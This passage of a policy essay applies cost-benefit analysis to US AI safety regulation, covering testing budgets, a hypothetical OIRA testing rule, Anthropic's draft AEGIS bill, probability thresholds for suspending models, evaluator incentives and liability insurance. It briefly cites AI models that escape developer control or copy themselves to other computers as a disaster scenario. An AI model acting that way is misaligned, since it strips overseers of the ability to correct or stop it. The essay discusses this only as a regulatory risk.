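People who want to apply cost-benefit analysis fully would also ask whether $10 million a year is enough for CAISSI. Matching its British counterpart would cost about $70 million more a year. The extra spending would be worthwhile if it prevented a $1 billion disaster once every 14 years, or a $1 trillion disaster once every 14,000 years. Even someone who thinks extinction from AI is extremely unlikely could find those odds plausible.

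As with asteroids, the right budget depends on how much risk the next dollar would remove. Suppose the first $100 million of testing lowers the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 5,000, and the next $100 million lowers it by 1 in 20,000. The first $100 million prevents $200 million of expected damage, but the second prevents only $50 million, so the government should stop after the first.

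Nobody has measured how much risk AI testing removes. CAISI could start by recording how often its tests lead a developer to fix a model, strengthen its safeguards or postpone a release. If it published the results, Congress could see what the money had bought.

### A testing rule at OIRA

Suppose Congress lets an agency require tests of frontier models, and the agency proposes that companies wait for the results before releasing a model. Companies finish 20 such models a year, and each test costs $10 million and takes five weeks, or about a tenth of a year. If each new model is worth $1.5 billion a year more to users than the one it replaces, each delay costs users $150 million. The rule would cost $3.2 billion a year, including $3 billion from delay.

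The agency wants to prevent an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and expects the tests to prevent one in five such disasters. The result depends on how likely the disaster is and whether releases have to wait:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Benefit of testing | Net benefit if releases wait | Net benefit if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $10 billion | $6.8 billion | $9.8 billion |
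| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | −$1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | −$3 billion | $0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | −$3.2 billion | −$180 million |

The proposal could fail before it leaves the agency. Estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than 100, so opponents could find a respectable source for a low figure such as 1 in 10,000. If the agency didn't choose a number, the benefits would have no dollar value, while the companies would supply an estimate of what delay costs them. California's first rules on automated decisions similarly had a dollar figure for their costs but not for their main benefits.

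President Trump's 10-for-1 order would also require the agency to offset the rule by finding ten others to repeal, with savings of $3.2 billion a year. But an agency worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons could plausibly claim the order's national security exemption.

At OIRA, the president's wishes might matter more than the calculation. Dudley reported in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during review and that OIRA returns less than 1 percent. A president who wanted the rule would probably get it, though OIRA might shorten the wait or exempt some models, while one who opposed it could use the negative figures to justify stopping it.

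Companies could then sue. Judges often accept a disputed assumption if the agency explains it, so an agency that explained why it chose 1 in 100 would be in a stronger position than one that gave no estimate. The 1991 asbestos decision, in which the court examined a ban product by product, suggests another risk. A judge who examined AI tests model by model would find that most of the tests had prevented nothing, although nobody could have known in advance which model was dangerous.

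The agency could use the same figures to write a better rule. Axios quotes a suggestion that the government assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter. For six companies, that would be 24 tests a year, costing $240 million, without delaying any release. The tests would also cover models that companies use internally before release. If these tests worked as well as those in the original proposal, the rule would break even at a yearly risk of about 1 in 830, rather than about 1 in 63. The main weakness is that a company could finish and release a dangerous model between tests.

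### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power than most of these bills would grant. Politico reported on the company's draft AEGIS bill on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The disaster would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

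Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on their conclusions. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, but Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes that it could not suspend the model itself. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

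Developers would also have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, even when no disaster was imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that, in the policy framework on which Anthropic based the bill, these duties apply only to developers of very large models who have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

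In early November Baker Botts called the bill an early, private draft, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it since. Several proposals compete with it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to seek injunctions.

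Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. President Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes.

### How likely the harm must be

The reported terms of AEGIS set a minimum size for a disaster but no minimum probability. A judge would have to decide what "foreseeable" and "imminent" mean, and existing law supports at least two interpretations.

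In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court said that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Under that standard, a model with a 10 percent chance of killing a million people might stay on the market, even though the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline, the federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that a smaller probability can be enough when the possible harm is greater. Appeals in AEGIS cases would normally go to that court, but the law it was interpreting refers to endangering public health and does not require an imminent risk.

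The *Ethyl* approach fits cost-benefit analysis better. If a suspension costs $500 million and would certainly prevent the disaster, the probability at which it becomes worthwhile depends on the damage:

| Damage if the disaster happens | Probability needed to justify suspension |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50 percent |
| $10 billion | 5 percent |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000 |

Any single probability threshold would therefore be too strict for some disasters or too lenient for others. Congress could write into the bill a threshold that falls as the potential harm grows, and require evaluators to report a range of probabilities. It could also require evidence, such as test results, that the model can do what people fear, to keep them from inventing tiny risks of enormous disasters.

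The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage are also inconsistent. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, 51 deaths amount to a loss of about $724 million, reasonably close to the $1 billion threshold for damage. But the Department of Transportation values preventing a serious injury at about a tenth of the VSL, so 51 serious injuries amount to only about $76 million. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable $900 million loss would fall below the damage threshold. A cyberattack that did that much damage and injured nobody would therefore not qualify, but one that injured 51 people could.

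### The arguments over AEGIS

Supporters can argue that the draft guards against fear and political pressure. Officials would have to convince a judge that a disaster was close before they could block a model, so a story that frightened voters would not be enough. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before the June export controls. This explains why an AI company would want a court to review such decisions, though it does not show that politics motivated the controls. The limits on size also resemble those in California's law, which developers already have to follow. The power to block a model would be a last resort, because the duties to test models and report incidents would apply well before a disaster was imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading AI companies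 had gone.

Critics can reply that the government would act too late. Once an AI system has copied itself to other computers, or someone has published a dangerous model, a court order against the developer may achieve nothing. The 72-hour deadline would not help much if evaluations were rare. If they were held every six months, a new danger would arise, on average, three months before the next one. The draft also bars other agencies from acting, even if they have better information, and leaves out harms such as chemical weapons. Bullock considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model without first going to court. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* questions whether the draft would be enough to keep an AI model under control.

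The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. A single federal standard would be cheaper to follow than several state ones, but it would leave less protection if the federal government failed to enforce it. Bullock (2026), commenting on a different bill in *Congress Should Do Something*, praised the federal safety framework but judged that overriding so many state laws would make the bill harmful on balance.

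The choice between AEGIS and the FRONTIER Act depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo. If a model is wrongly suspended for two weeks, the company loses money and useful work is delayed, but access can be restored, whereas a wrongful release may be permanent. That favors letting an official suspend a model for a few days while a judge considers the evidence. A short limit and a requirement to publish reasons would partly protect companies from an official who acted out of panic or spite.

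### Who would supply the evidence

All of these bodies would depend on information that developers hold. Under AEGIS, evaluators would obtain and interpret much of it, and developers could pay the evaluators. The ban on payments tied to results would prevent the most direct form of bribery, but an evaluator who expects to be rehired would still have a reason to please the client.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' reports can depend on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected some factories to have auditors assigned to them, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that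 a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring the danger of an AI model. Still, Congress could copy the method cheaply by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on developers.

The department would also need its own specialists to repeat some of the tests and explain the results to a judge. CAISSI is the obvious candidate, but if it also reports to the White House, a judge may suspect that the president's preferences influenced its evidence. Publishing the methods and results, except for details that would help attackers, would let outside researchers check them.

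### Whether insurers could do the job

Insurers have regulated dangerous technology before. In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers also inspected them, because preventing explosions saved them money. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in a 2012 article that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than government can. If AI developers had to buy liability insurance, insurers could charge lower premiums to developers with better security, and would lose money if they misjudged the risk.

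This works best for harms that are common enough to count and small enough to insure. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion. Each year the developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of damage and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion:

| Possible disaster | Expected yearly loss to the public | Expected yearly cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, 1 in 100 | $10 million | $10 million |
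| $1 trillion, 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |

The insurance premium would reflect only about 1 percent of the total expected harm. A safety measure that halved the chance of the larger disaster would be worth $500 million a year to the public but only $500,000 to the insurer, so the insurer would have little reason to demand it.

Nuclear power has the same problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy private insurance and agree to contribute to a common fund after a large accident. The insurance and the fund together would pay roughly $16 billion, less than 1 percent of the $2 trillion of damage that von Hippel and Schoeppner estimated for an average fire in a spent fuel pool.

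Insurers are also wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI. Congress could make developers buy insurance, but it could not make insurers sell it at an affordable price unless the government took on part of the risk, as it does for terrorism.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the risk of a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Developers and their insurers would then have a reason to reduce that risk. But to set the damages, a court would have to estimate the probability of the larger disaster, and a jury that had just heard about a frightening near miss might overestimate it.
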